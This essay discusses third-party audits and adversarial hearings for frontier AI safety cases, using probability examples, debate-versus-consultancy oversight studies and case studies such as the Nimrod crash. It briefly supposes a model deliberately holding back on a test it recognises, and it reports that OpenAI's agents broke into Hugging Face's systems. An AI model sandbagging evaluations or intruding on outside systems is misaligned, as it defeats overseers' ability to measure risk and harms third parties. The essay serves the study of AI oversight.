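# Designing third-party audits of frontier AI developers' safety cases

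## Safety cases, audits and hearings

A safety case argues step by step, from evidence, that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to build a system or put it into service. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have recently begun to write them too. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety claims and practices using information that the public cannot see. A hearing is the stage of an audit where the decision-makers hear evidence and arguments, which others can question.

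*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, "defensible" arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A defensible argument can withstand criticism, so much of designing an audit is making sure that there is a competent critic who has the evidence and is heard before the decision is made.

### The parts of a safety case

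*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. The arguments form a hierarchy of claims which, if all true, imply that the system meets the objectives. Evidence supports those claims, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. A folder of test results has no argument in it, so it is not a safety case, and neither is a list of good practices that the developer followed. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In legal terms, the developer bears the burden of proof and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

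Buhl and colleagues sketch an example, and a cut-down version of it shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a developer wants to release a model, M, to anyone with a free online account. The developer counts the risk as unacceptable if M has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The top claim is that M, released in this way, stays below that line. To support it the developer makes an "inability argument", which holds that M is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it attempts to. The top claim then rests on several sub-claims:

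- Experts have identified the routes by which a model could cause an event of that size.
- Each route requires a particular capability, which the developer marks as a red line.
- M falls short of every red line. For instance, M cannot break into a power station's control system without an expert's help.
- M will still fall short after a year of better prompts and better supporting software.

The power station and the following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the developer built a simulated control system and let M attack it 50 times, and every attack failed. This is evidence for the third sub-claim, but it is weaker than it looks. If M's true success rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 50 independent attempts would be (1 − *p*)^50, which drops to 5% only when *p* reaches about 5.8%. So the test rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, a success rate above roughly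 6%. It doesn't rule out a rate of 1%, at which an attacker with a thousand attempts would expect ten successes. The gap between "under 6% per attempt" and "under one in ten million per year" is very wide, and the developer can fill it only with arguments about how many people would try, what else would have to go wrong, and what would stop them.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of this structure. It can undermine the evidence if, for example, M may have recognised the simulation as a test and held back. It can undermine an inference from sound evidence if the testers gave M crude tools and a determined attacker would build better ones. It can also contradict a claim directly, as when an outside researcher reports that M has already broken into such a system. Answering one of these doubts does not answer the others. More trials would make the 6% figure more precise but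 would not address the suspicion that M held back.

The scope of a safety case is also hard to set. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary, which usually encloses the parts of the world that the designer controls. A boundary that is too tight leaves some risks out of the argument, while one that is too wide makes the designer answer for things beyond anyone's control. For M, someone must decide whether the boundary includes the computers that store the model and the developer's own staff who use it before release. Engineers also assure a system only for stated operating conditions, and they usually consider intended use rather than hostile use. Both habits suit AI poorly, because the operating conditions of a public chatbot are more or less whatever people type into it, and some of the gravest risks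 come from users who mean harm.

The scope also determines when the safety case expires. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the case includes a buffer for a year of improved prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Once the model has used up that buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

### From industrial accidents to AI training runs

Safety cases emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had long assured safety by following design rules for each product. According to Buhl and colleagues, a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases made companies responsible for doing so. The method later spread to defence, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicles. Practitioners mostly consider it effective, but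 there is little empirical evidence either way, and some critics argue that safety cases create false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review.

OpenAI has published the most explicit recent account of how an AI developer wants to use safety cases. Its post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.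 The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines leave out the later stages, in which staff and then customers use the model.

The procedure in OpenAI's training safety guidelines matters more here than the technical content. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report, the safety documentation must cover training for alignment (getting the model to act as its developers intend), containment and live monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and each can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to verify the argument, though 卜 does not specify whether they come from outside the company. If a new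 problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

That step is adversarial, though OpenAI was still putting it into practice when it published the guidelines. It is also internal, since the person who writes the dissent and the people who hold the vetoes all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the list but wanted more vetoes, including for the board and members of the technical staff. He doubted that the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

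By 18 November the wording had changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The new wording does not establish whether the documents behind those reviews meet the September ideal, since a company can have a safety-case process well before its safety cases would satisfy a nuclear inspector.

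### Testing, compliance checks, audits and hearings

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that answer different questions. Model M can serve for all of them.

Testing a model means measuring what it does. Testers can't tell from the result of 50 attacks on a simulated control system whether 50 was enough or whether that system was the right one to simulate.

A compliance check compares the developer's conduct with its own framework, the company-wide policy on how it will assess and reduce risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), is one such document and sets out how the company's practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. If M's developer promised to run the control-system test before release and did run it, the developer complied, even if the promise was a poor one. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety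 case also has to justify the framework and explain why a model that stays under the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release.

The auditor of a safety case assesses whether its argument holds. The auditor may also rerun tests and check compliance, but the finding is about whether all of that evidence supports the top claim.

At a hearing, people present that material to the panel that will rule on the safety case, and answer questions about it. The hearing is one-sided (lawyers say *ex parte*) if only the developer presents evidence. In a two-sided hearing, a challenger assigned to find and present the flaws also speaks. An audit can end in a written report without a hearing.

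### How much an audit can establish

Two audits of the same model can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

The January 2026 paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level of auditing then in practice and recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI in general. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly assess the properties of one system. After an AAL-1 audit, a reader may conclude that the system has the tested properties, provided that the company gave the auditor accurate information.

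AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company. The reader can therefore take less on trust and draw some conclusions about the organisation around M as well as about M itself.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. As the levels rise, auditors make fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-3, a reader would depend less on the company's word than at AAL-2, but could not exclude a serious deception. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out deception by the company that would materially change the findings.

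This limits what any panel can decide today. If a panel accepts M's safety case on AAL-1 evidence, it does so on the condition that the developer was honest, and the ruling ought to state that condition.

The levels also show a mismatch between safety cases and audits. A safety case concerns one system in one setting, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. M's case could be flawless on public release and still not address whether a thief could copy the model. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions fail.

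### The roles and the order of an audit

A full audit with a hearing has five roles. The developer writes the safety case and defends it. The auditor checks the evidence and reports what it shows, whichever side that helps. The challenger argues against the case. The panel rules on the case. The regulator, a public authority, receives notice of the proceedings and may have the power to enforce the result. The auditor and challenger should be different people, because someone whose job is to attack a case would find it hard to report on it neutrally.

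The regulator's role is the least developed for AI. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks. The UK government's AI Security Institute stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

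The steps run in the following order. The last column separates existing practice from proposals.

| Step | What happens | For AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The regulator learns that a safety case is under review, what the panel will decide and when | Some laws require reports to an authority; notice of a hearing is a proposal |
| Appointments | The auditor, challenger and panel take up their roles | OpenAI has signed agreements with outside assessors; an outside challenger and panel are proposals |
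| Disclosure | The developer hands over evidence, including evidence that hurts its case | Partial: assessors see the internal material that their agreements cover |
| Review | The auditor checks the evidence, the challenger sets out defeaters and the developer answers | Partial: outside assessments, and OpenAI's internal dissent reports |
| Hearing | Both sides present to the panel and take questions | Proposal |
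| Decision | The panel accepts or rejects the case and gives reasons | Company leaders decide; a ruling by an outside panel is a proposal |

The outside assessors in the table are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they signed up in November 2026 to work with access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI describing their first assessments as "complementing our safety cases". The assessors investigate and publish, but they don't rule on the safety cases, and OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model.

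Some people want outsiders to have the power to stop a developer. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes a regime in which a company must halt development whenever third-party auditors find its safety case unconvincing, until it has dealt with their concerns. He argues that blocking only dangerous deployments leaves other dangers untouched, such as the theft of a company's algorithms, and may slow progress too late. He also objects to relying on safety cases, because arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm works only while the model is weak. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and would probably end up approving dangerous work.

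In principle, the burden of proof answers the objection about safety cases, because if no compelling case exists, the developer loses and the model stays unreleased. Westover predicts that real auditors would not enforce this rule. He may well be right about auditors whom the developer selects and pays, and who hear evidence only from the developer. It is unclear whether a panel that also heard from a challenger would do better, and his argument that auditors lack a mature science of risk assessment would apply to that panel too.

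## How one-sided evidence misleads a panel

A panel that hears only from the developer can reach the wrong decision even if everything the developer tells it is true. The developer may leave out bad results, choose tests that a dangerous model can pass, or sincerely misread its own evidence. A rule that prevents one of these problems may not prevent the others. The probabilities in the calculations below are invented for illustration.

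### Leaving out the failures

Suppose a safe model passes each safety test with probability 0.95, an unsafe model passes each with probability 0.7, and the results for a given model are independent. A developer runs ten tests on its model, M. M passes five and fails five, and the developer shows the panel only the five passes.

The panel can weigh this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if M is safe divided by the probability of seeing it if M is unsafe. A ratio above 1 favours safety. Each pass has a ratio of 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36, so five passes have a combined ratio of (0.95/0.7)^5, or about 4.6. A panel that was 60% confident that M is safe beforehand would now be 87% confident.

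Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.3, or one-sixth. The ratio for the full record is therefore 4.6 × (1/6)^5, or about 0.0006, which gives odds of roughly 1,700 to 1 that M is unsafe. If the same panel saw all ten results, it would put the chance that M is safe below 0.1%.

The gap is this large because failures are far more informative than passes. An unsafe model passes most of these tests, so a pass is weak evidence of safety, and it takes about six passes to offset one failure. A developer who omits a handful of failures from a long report may have removed most of its information.

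A developer that runs enough tests can make its evidence nearly worthless without making a false statement, by choosing which results to submit. Suppose it runs twenty tests and submits ten passes. A panel that believes those were the only ten tests would calculate a likelihood ratio of about 21 in favour of safety. But an unsafe model passes at least ten tests out of twenty 98% of the time, so the developer could almost always submit the same file for an unsafe model. The true ratio is therefore about 1.02, which is almost no evidence of safety.

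### Choosing a test that a dangerous model can pass

Making the developer hand over every result is only a partial remedy, because the developer would still decide which tests to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out in *Bayesian Persuasion* how much a party can gain from that kind of choice.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks guilt is 30% likely and convicts if the evidence makes it at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must report the outcome in full. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts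 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly from its result.

The same calculation works for a safety case. Suppose the panel starts out 60% confident that the model is safe and approves at 80% or above. Without evidence, it rejects the model. The developer picks a test that every safe model passes and that an unsafe model passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the panel's confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4*q*). The developer wants the highest *q* that keeps this at 0.8 or above, which is 0.375. The model then passes with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375, or 75%.

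| Out of 100 models | A test that always separates safe from unsafe | The test that suits the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and approved | 60 | 60 |
| Unsafe and approved | 0 | 15 |
| Unsafe and rejected | 40 | 25 |

A fifth of the approved models are unsafe, which is the most an 80% bar allows. That bar makes sense if releasing an unsafe model does four times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. If each safe model does one unit of good, the 60 safe models approved do 60 units of good and the 15 unsafe ones do 60 units of harm. The testing has therefore benefited only the developer, and the panel would have done just as well by rejecting every model without considering the evidence.

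Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove a result that could help an auditor recognise such tests. When the sender's preferred design leads the receiver to the decision the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that this decision is right. In safety terms, a failure on the developer's ideal test is conclusive, but a pass is not. The simulated control system from the previous section would fit this pattern if the testers gave M crude tools. A model that breaks in with crude tools is plainly dangerous, but one that doesn't may be safe or may only need better tools.

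The model assumes that the developer knows no more than the panel when it picks the test, and that the developer cannot hide the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the second condition roughly holds in some real settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Registering tests in advance would deal with the hidden failures in the earlier example, but not with lenient tests, which a developer can register, run as registered and report honestly.

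A proof establishes that no other way of communicating gives the sender a larger gain, so 75% is the ceiling for a panel that reasons correctly from the same starting estimate. That ceiling does not apply to a panel that takes the developer's selection at face value.

A second set of tests helps less if the developer can adjust its own test in response. Suppose a challenger runs a test that never fails a safe model and catches half of the unsafe ones. If the developer's design stays fixed, the 15 unsafe approvals fall to 7.5. But a developer who anticipates the challenger's test can relax its own until unsafe models pass it with probability 0.75. The challenger misses half of those, so the approval rate returns to 75%, with a fifth of the approvals unsafe. To bring the error rate below a fifth, the challenger must catch more than 62.5% of unsafe models, because by then the developer's test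 already passes every unsafe model and can't be relaxed further. This assumes that the two tests miss unsafe models independently. If both miss the same ones, the challenger is less effective. A challenger who can run strong tests of its own is therefore a much stronger safeguard than one who only comments on the developer's tests.

### Confirmation bias in writers and readers

Everyone in these calculations understands the evidence correctly. Confirmation bias is a different problem because it affects people who are trying to be fair. Psychologists generally use the term to mean that people gather and use evidence selectively without realizing it, unlike a lawyer or debater, who is openly partisan.

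One-sided evidence can mislead a panel even when no results are hidden. Imagine that a safety team reruns only the tests a model failed, blames the set-up for one failure in three, and records those as passes. The pass rate rises from 0.7 to 0.8 for unsafe models and from 0.95 to about 0.97 for safe ones. Ten passes out of ten would have given a likelihood ratio of 21 in favour of the model being safe, but with these corrections the ratio is only about 6.6. The team can defend each correction, and the panel cannot see the pattern from the final record.

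Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases for relying on one-sided evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) groups her objections with those of the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006. These critics object that engineers look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached, and that they often write the safety case once the system is finished, when the pressure to show that it is safe is greatest. They also object that some engineers treat the case as paperwork. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes company employees who spend their time writing elaborate arguments that the system is safe and little time making it safe.

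The burden of proof does not solve this problem, because whoever writes a safety case is still arguing for a conclusion that their employer chose in advance. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that writing safety cases would be bad for the judgement of researchers at AI developers because it gets them into the mindset of arguing why a model is safe. He would rather have them report on risks. Joshua Clymer, who has worked on AI safety cases, has found the exercise useful for his own thinking. It made him take seriously the failures that are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur once many people use the model. Both views are practitioners' judgements, and the same person could easily experience both effects.

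People who review a safety case may adopt the bias of those who wrote it. In a 2014 exchange on an engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae relayed Leveson's suggestion that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when regulators should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why, if the problem is so big, engineers who approve civil aerospace designs don't suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under safety-case regimes and in aerospace certification, and that he had seen no sign of systematic bias in the assessors he knew.

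This is a fair objection to the claim that safety cases are worse than other methods. It is weaker evidence that the bias is absent, since assessors in both systems could share it, and a colleague's impression is a poor way to detect a bias that the people affected do not notice. Supporters of safety cases have conceded part of the point. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of the method as resting on false premises, but they count the risk of confirmation bias among the credible ones. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

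Hawkins wants authors to challenge a safety case as they write it. Under his method, the author develops one level of the argument, looks for challenges to it, decides how to address them and does that work before starting the next level. An independent review follows. In his example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the author sets out to discover whether that is true. The example shows how to follow the method but not how much bias it removes. The people looking for challenges at the early stages may still be the ones who hope to find none.

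### When silence counts against the developer

A panel can correct for much of this because it knows that the developer wants approval, so it can assume that anything missing from the safety case is missing for a reason. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a decision-maker may not need competing parties to bring out all the relevant information if it is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and about what the parties want.

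Suppose the panel knows that the developer ran ten tests and could prove the result of each. A developer with ten passes shows them all, so a panel that sees an incomplete record knows there was at least one failure and fears there were more. A developer with nine passes therefore does best to reveal its single failure, so that the panel doesn't confuse it with developers that had five. The same then applies to a developer with eight passes, and so on down. Only the developer with the worst record has nothing to gain by disclosing its results. A panel that sees five passes out of ten known tests will therefore read the other five as failures and arrive at the ratio of 0.0006 without being shown them.

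All of this depends on the panel knowing that the developer ran ten tests. Suppose the panel instead thinks five tests and ten tests equally likely, whether or not the model is safe. It still knows that the developer shows only passes, so five passes could mean five out of five or five out of ten. A safe model is far more likely to produce the first result than the second, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.9 in favour of safety. A panel that starts 60% confident that the model is safe ends at 81% and approves it. Even if the panel were 90% sure that the developer had run ten tests, it would end at about 51%, whereas if it were certain, it would end below 0.1%.

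| What the panel believes about the number of tests | Confidence that M is safe after seeing five passes |
|---|---|
| Certainly five | 87% |
| Five or ten, equally likely | 81% |
| Ten, with 90% probability | 51% |
| Certainly ten | below 0.1% |

Suspecting that a developer has withheld results is therefore a poor substitute for having a list of the tests it ran. Even if the panel is 90% sure that the missing results exist, the remaining doubt helps the developer more than anything it could say at the hearing. The panel also can't treat every missing result as a failure if developers sometimes withhold results because publishing them would help attackers, and a developer with something to hide can give the same explanation.

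People also tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders could choose whether to reveal private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and they were on average right about how receivers would react. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. A panel on frontier AI would get very little feedback, because it would hear few cases and would seldom find out whether a model it rejected would have caused harm.

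An opposing party can help. According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated or badly informed decision-maker, but it can make up for the lack of knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A second party that wants roughly what the developer wants adds little. Adding parties can even do harm. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, senders may each reveal less because others are also revealing, and the receiver can end up worse off than with fewer senders. An audit that appoints a challenger and then relaxes the developer's own duty to disclose could leave the panel worse off in the same way.

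### People who knew they had heard one side

People who know they have heard only one side of an argument may not correct for it. The best direct test of this is *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996). The researchers gave students short accounts of legal disputes, followed by the arguments of one side, both sides or neither. The students then predicted how many of 20 jurors, each of whom had read both sides and voted separately, would favour the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly told the one-sided groups that the jurors had seen more than they had. The missing arguments contained no new facts, and a student could have roughly worked them out from the background.

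The students still leaned towards whichever side they had heard. In the first experiment, with 137 participants and six cases, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff. The average was 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's arguments and 11.3 among those who read both. When 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the averages were 12.6, 7.7 and 9.9, so the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9.

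Hearing one side also made people more confident. Each participant gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true number of votes. In the first experiment, the range averaged 10.4 votes wide for those who had heard one side and 11.1 for those who had heard both. The one-sided groups should have given wider ranges, because they had an extra source of uncertainty. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those of the plaintiff-only group were clearly less accurate. The difference in width is small, but it counts against treating a panel's confidence as a sign that the hearing went well.

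The bias was strongest in evenly balanced cases with persuasive arguments on both sides, and small when the jurors were nearly unanimous. If the same is true of safety cases, a one-sided hearing would do the most harm in close cases, which are the reason to hold a hearing, and the least harm when a model is obviously safe or obviously dangerous.

In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues tried a simple remedy. Before predicting the vote, half of the 149 participants were asked whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The average gap between the plaintiff and defendant versions fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7, so more than a third of the bias remained. Those asked rated the absent side as only slightly weaker, which suggests that the other participants had mostly failed to think about it, rather than considered and dismissed it.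 A panel could easily adopt the same habit by writing down the best case against the model before it deliberates. This would help only as far as the panel can imagine the other side, so it might bring out counter-arguments but not the results of tests the panel has never heard of.

One-sided evidence can hurt the side that presents it if the evidence is weak. Brown University (2011) reported experiments by the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman on the "weak evidence effect", in which people who receive one weak piece of support for a prediction can judge it less likely than people who receive none. In one example, the evidence for the prediction that at least a fifth of American cars will be hybrid or electric by 2025 is a Senate bill that offers buyers of such cars a $250 tax credit. A thin safety case might therefore lower a panel's confidence that a system is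 safe. But the effect is hardly a safeguard, because it doesn't protect a panel from selected evidence that looks strong, and it puts developers who present modest but genuine evidence at a disadvantage.

### One AI adviser or two

AI researchers have compared one-sided and two-sided advice on questions with known correct answers, to learn how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In "debate", two advisers argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. In "consultancy", the judge questions a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

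*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested judges on reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Human advisers could read the whole story, but judges saw only the passages the advisers quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two opposing advisers and 74% of the time after a consultation with one. When the researchers compared the human advisers with less skilled AI ones, greater skill seemed to make debates more accurate and consultations less accurate. This suggests that a capable developer may be more likely to mislead a panel if it speaks alone.

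*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used AI advisers on questions of the same kind. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for instance by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing one.

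Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with weaker AI models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the answer that the single adviser argued for. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on the reading questions, where the advisers had a text that the judge lacked, but had mixed results where everyone had the same information.

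All of these experiments used models that are now well out of date, and their exact scores matter less than the pattern. In 2025, research moved towards questions on which people already hold strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and found that they judged more accurately with two opposed AI advisers than with one. That setting is closer to a panel whose members arrive with opinions about AI risk, though the researchers still had accepted answers to check the judgements against.

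A safety case differs from these tasks in ways that mostly make the panel's job harder. On a reading question, both debaters can read the whole story, and the judge can trust that a quotation is real. A challenger to a safety case may see only what the developer hands over, and the deciding evidence may not exist yet because nobody has run the test. There is also no answer key for a claim such as "M has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe". Most of these experiments also make the consultant wrong half the time by design, whereas most of a real developer's models may well be safe enough. The ten-point gap in the 2023 study is therefore weak evidence of how often a real developer would mislead a panel.

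The direction of the result probably carries over to disputes about evidence that both sides can see, such as whether 50 failed attacks support the claim that M cannot break into a control system. The mixed results of Kenton and colleagues don't apply to disputes about evidence that only the developer holds, because their debaters always had at least as much information as the judge. A challenger who knows no more than the panel can point out that a test was lenient, but would have to ask for the records or run a better test to find out whether M is dangerous.

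## One-sided review in practice: an aircraft, a secret court and AI developers

Real reviews, unlike the debate experiments, rarely have known correct answers to check against, but sometimes a crash or an investigation reveals years later what the reviewers overlooked. That happened with a British military aircraft and an American surveillance court. Outside reviews of AI developers are too recent to have been tested this way, so the evidence about them comes mostly from the reviewers' own accounts.

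### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had concluded that the aircraft was safe. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems, a defence contractor, drew up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. The project team and QinetiQ could both have objected, but neither had the job of arguing that the aircraft was unsafe. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

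The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case missed a serious fire hazard. A duct carrying very hot air passed close to places where fuel could collect, and a modification for air-to-air refuelling had given fuel another way to escape. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's summary, in which he concluded that they would have found these risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft if they had worked with proper skill and care.

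He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Thirty years without a fire of this kind rules out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about one per decade across the fleet, because fires striking at random at that rate would have a 5% chance of not occurring in 30 years. The record is even weaker evidence for an aircraft that has aged or changed, because flights made before a modification provide no evidence about the hazards it introduced.

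The assumption did the most damage when the work was signed off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and that the hot duct was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and did not disclose how much work remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read them. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the duct as a "tolerable" risk.

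Unlike the hidden test results in the previous section, the open hazards were recorded in the reports, and anyone who counted them would have seen that much of the analysis was unfinished. Disclosure did not help, because the recipients did not have to show that they had read the reports, whereas a challenger would have had a reason to count the hazards.

Haddon-Cave later told the Piper 25 oil and gas conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. One was to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by asking what could bring the aircraft down instead of how to show that it was safe. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles for them: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. Several of these principles address faults that Haddon-Cave (2017) described in a speech to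 the nuclear industry, including excessive length, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operate the equipment, and audits that checked only the process.

Shorter documents would probably have helped, because the reviewers did not read the long ones. It is less clear that changing the name would make much difference. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, calls its documents "risk reports" but still argues in them that the risk is very low.

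### A court that hears only the government

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may monitor people in the United States whom it suspects of acting for a foreign power. The government must show probable cause for each target, and normally nobody appears on the target's behalf. Judges also approve ordinary wiretaps without hearing from the target, but the target may be able to challenge the wiretap in court later. The Justice Department's inspector general told a Senate committee that the surveillance court's orders had not faced that kind of challenge (Horowitz, 2019, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*).

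The court heard from no opposing party, so it relied on a duty of candour, which requires a party that appears alone to tell the judge the facts that hurt its case as well as those that help. The FBI added the Woods Procedures in 2001, after errors in numerous applications. These procedures require an agent to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor to confirm that the file is complete.

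Both safeguards failed in the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The court approved the first application in October 2016 and three renewals in 2017. Horowitz found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 in total by the last renewal. The applications relied entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a private investigator, for the allegation that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that raised serious doubts about those reports. The investigators did not pass it on to the Justice Department, so the court never saw it in the renewals.

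The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2020) identifies omissions as the most common fault. Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, and had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, including at least one discussed in the applications. A Justice Department lawyer knew that Page claimed to have had a relationship of this kind and raised it with the FBI. When the agent replied that it was "outside scope", the lawyer did not pursue it. While the FBI was preparing the final renewal, one of its own lawyers altered an email from the other agency to describe Page as "not a source".

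The duty of candour was weak here because the lawyers who owed it depended on agents for the facts, and the agents gave too little attention to facts that weakened their case. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence of intentional misconduct by the case agents who helped prepare the applications, though he found their explanations unsatisfactory. Even if everyone had followed the Woods Procedures, they could not have ensured that the applications included those facts, because an agent can document every sentence in an application and still leave out a fact that would have changed the judge's mind.

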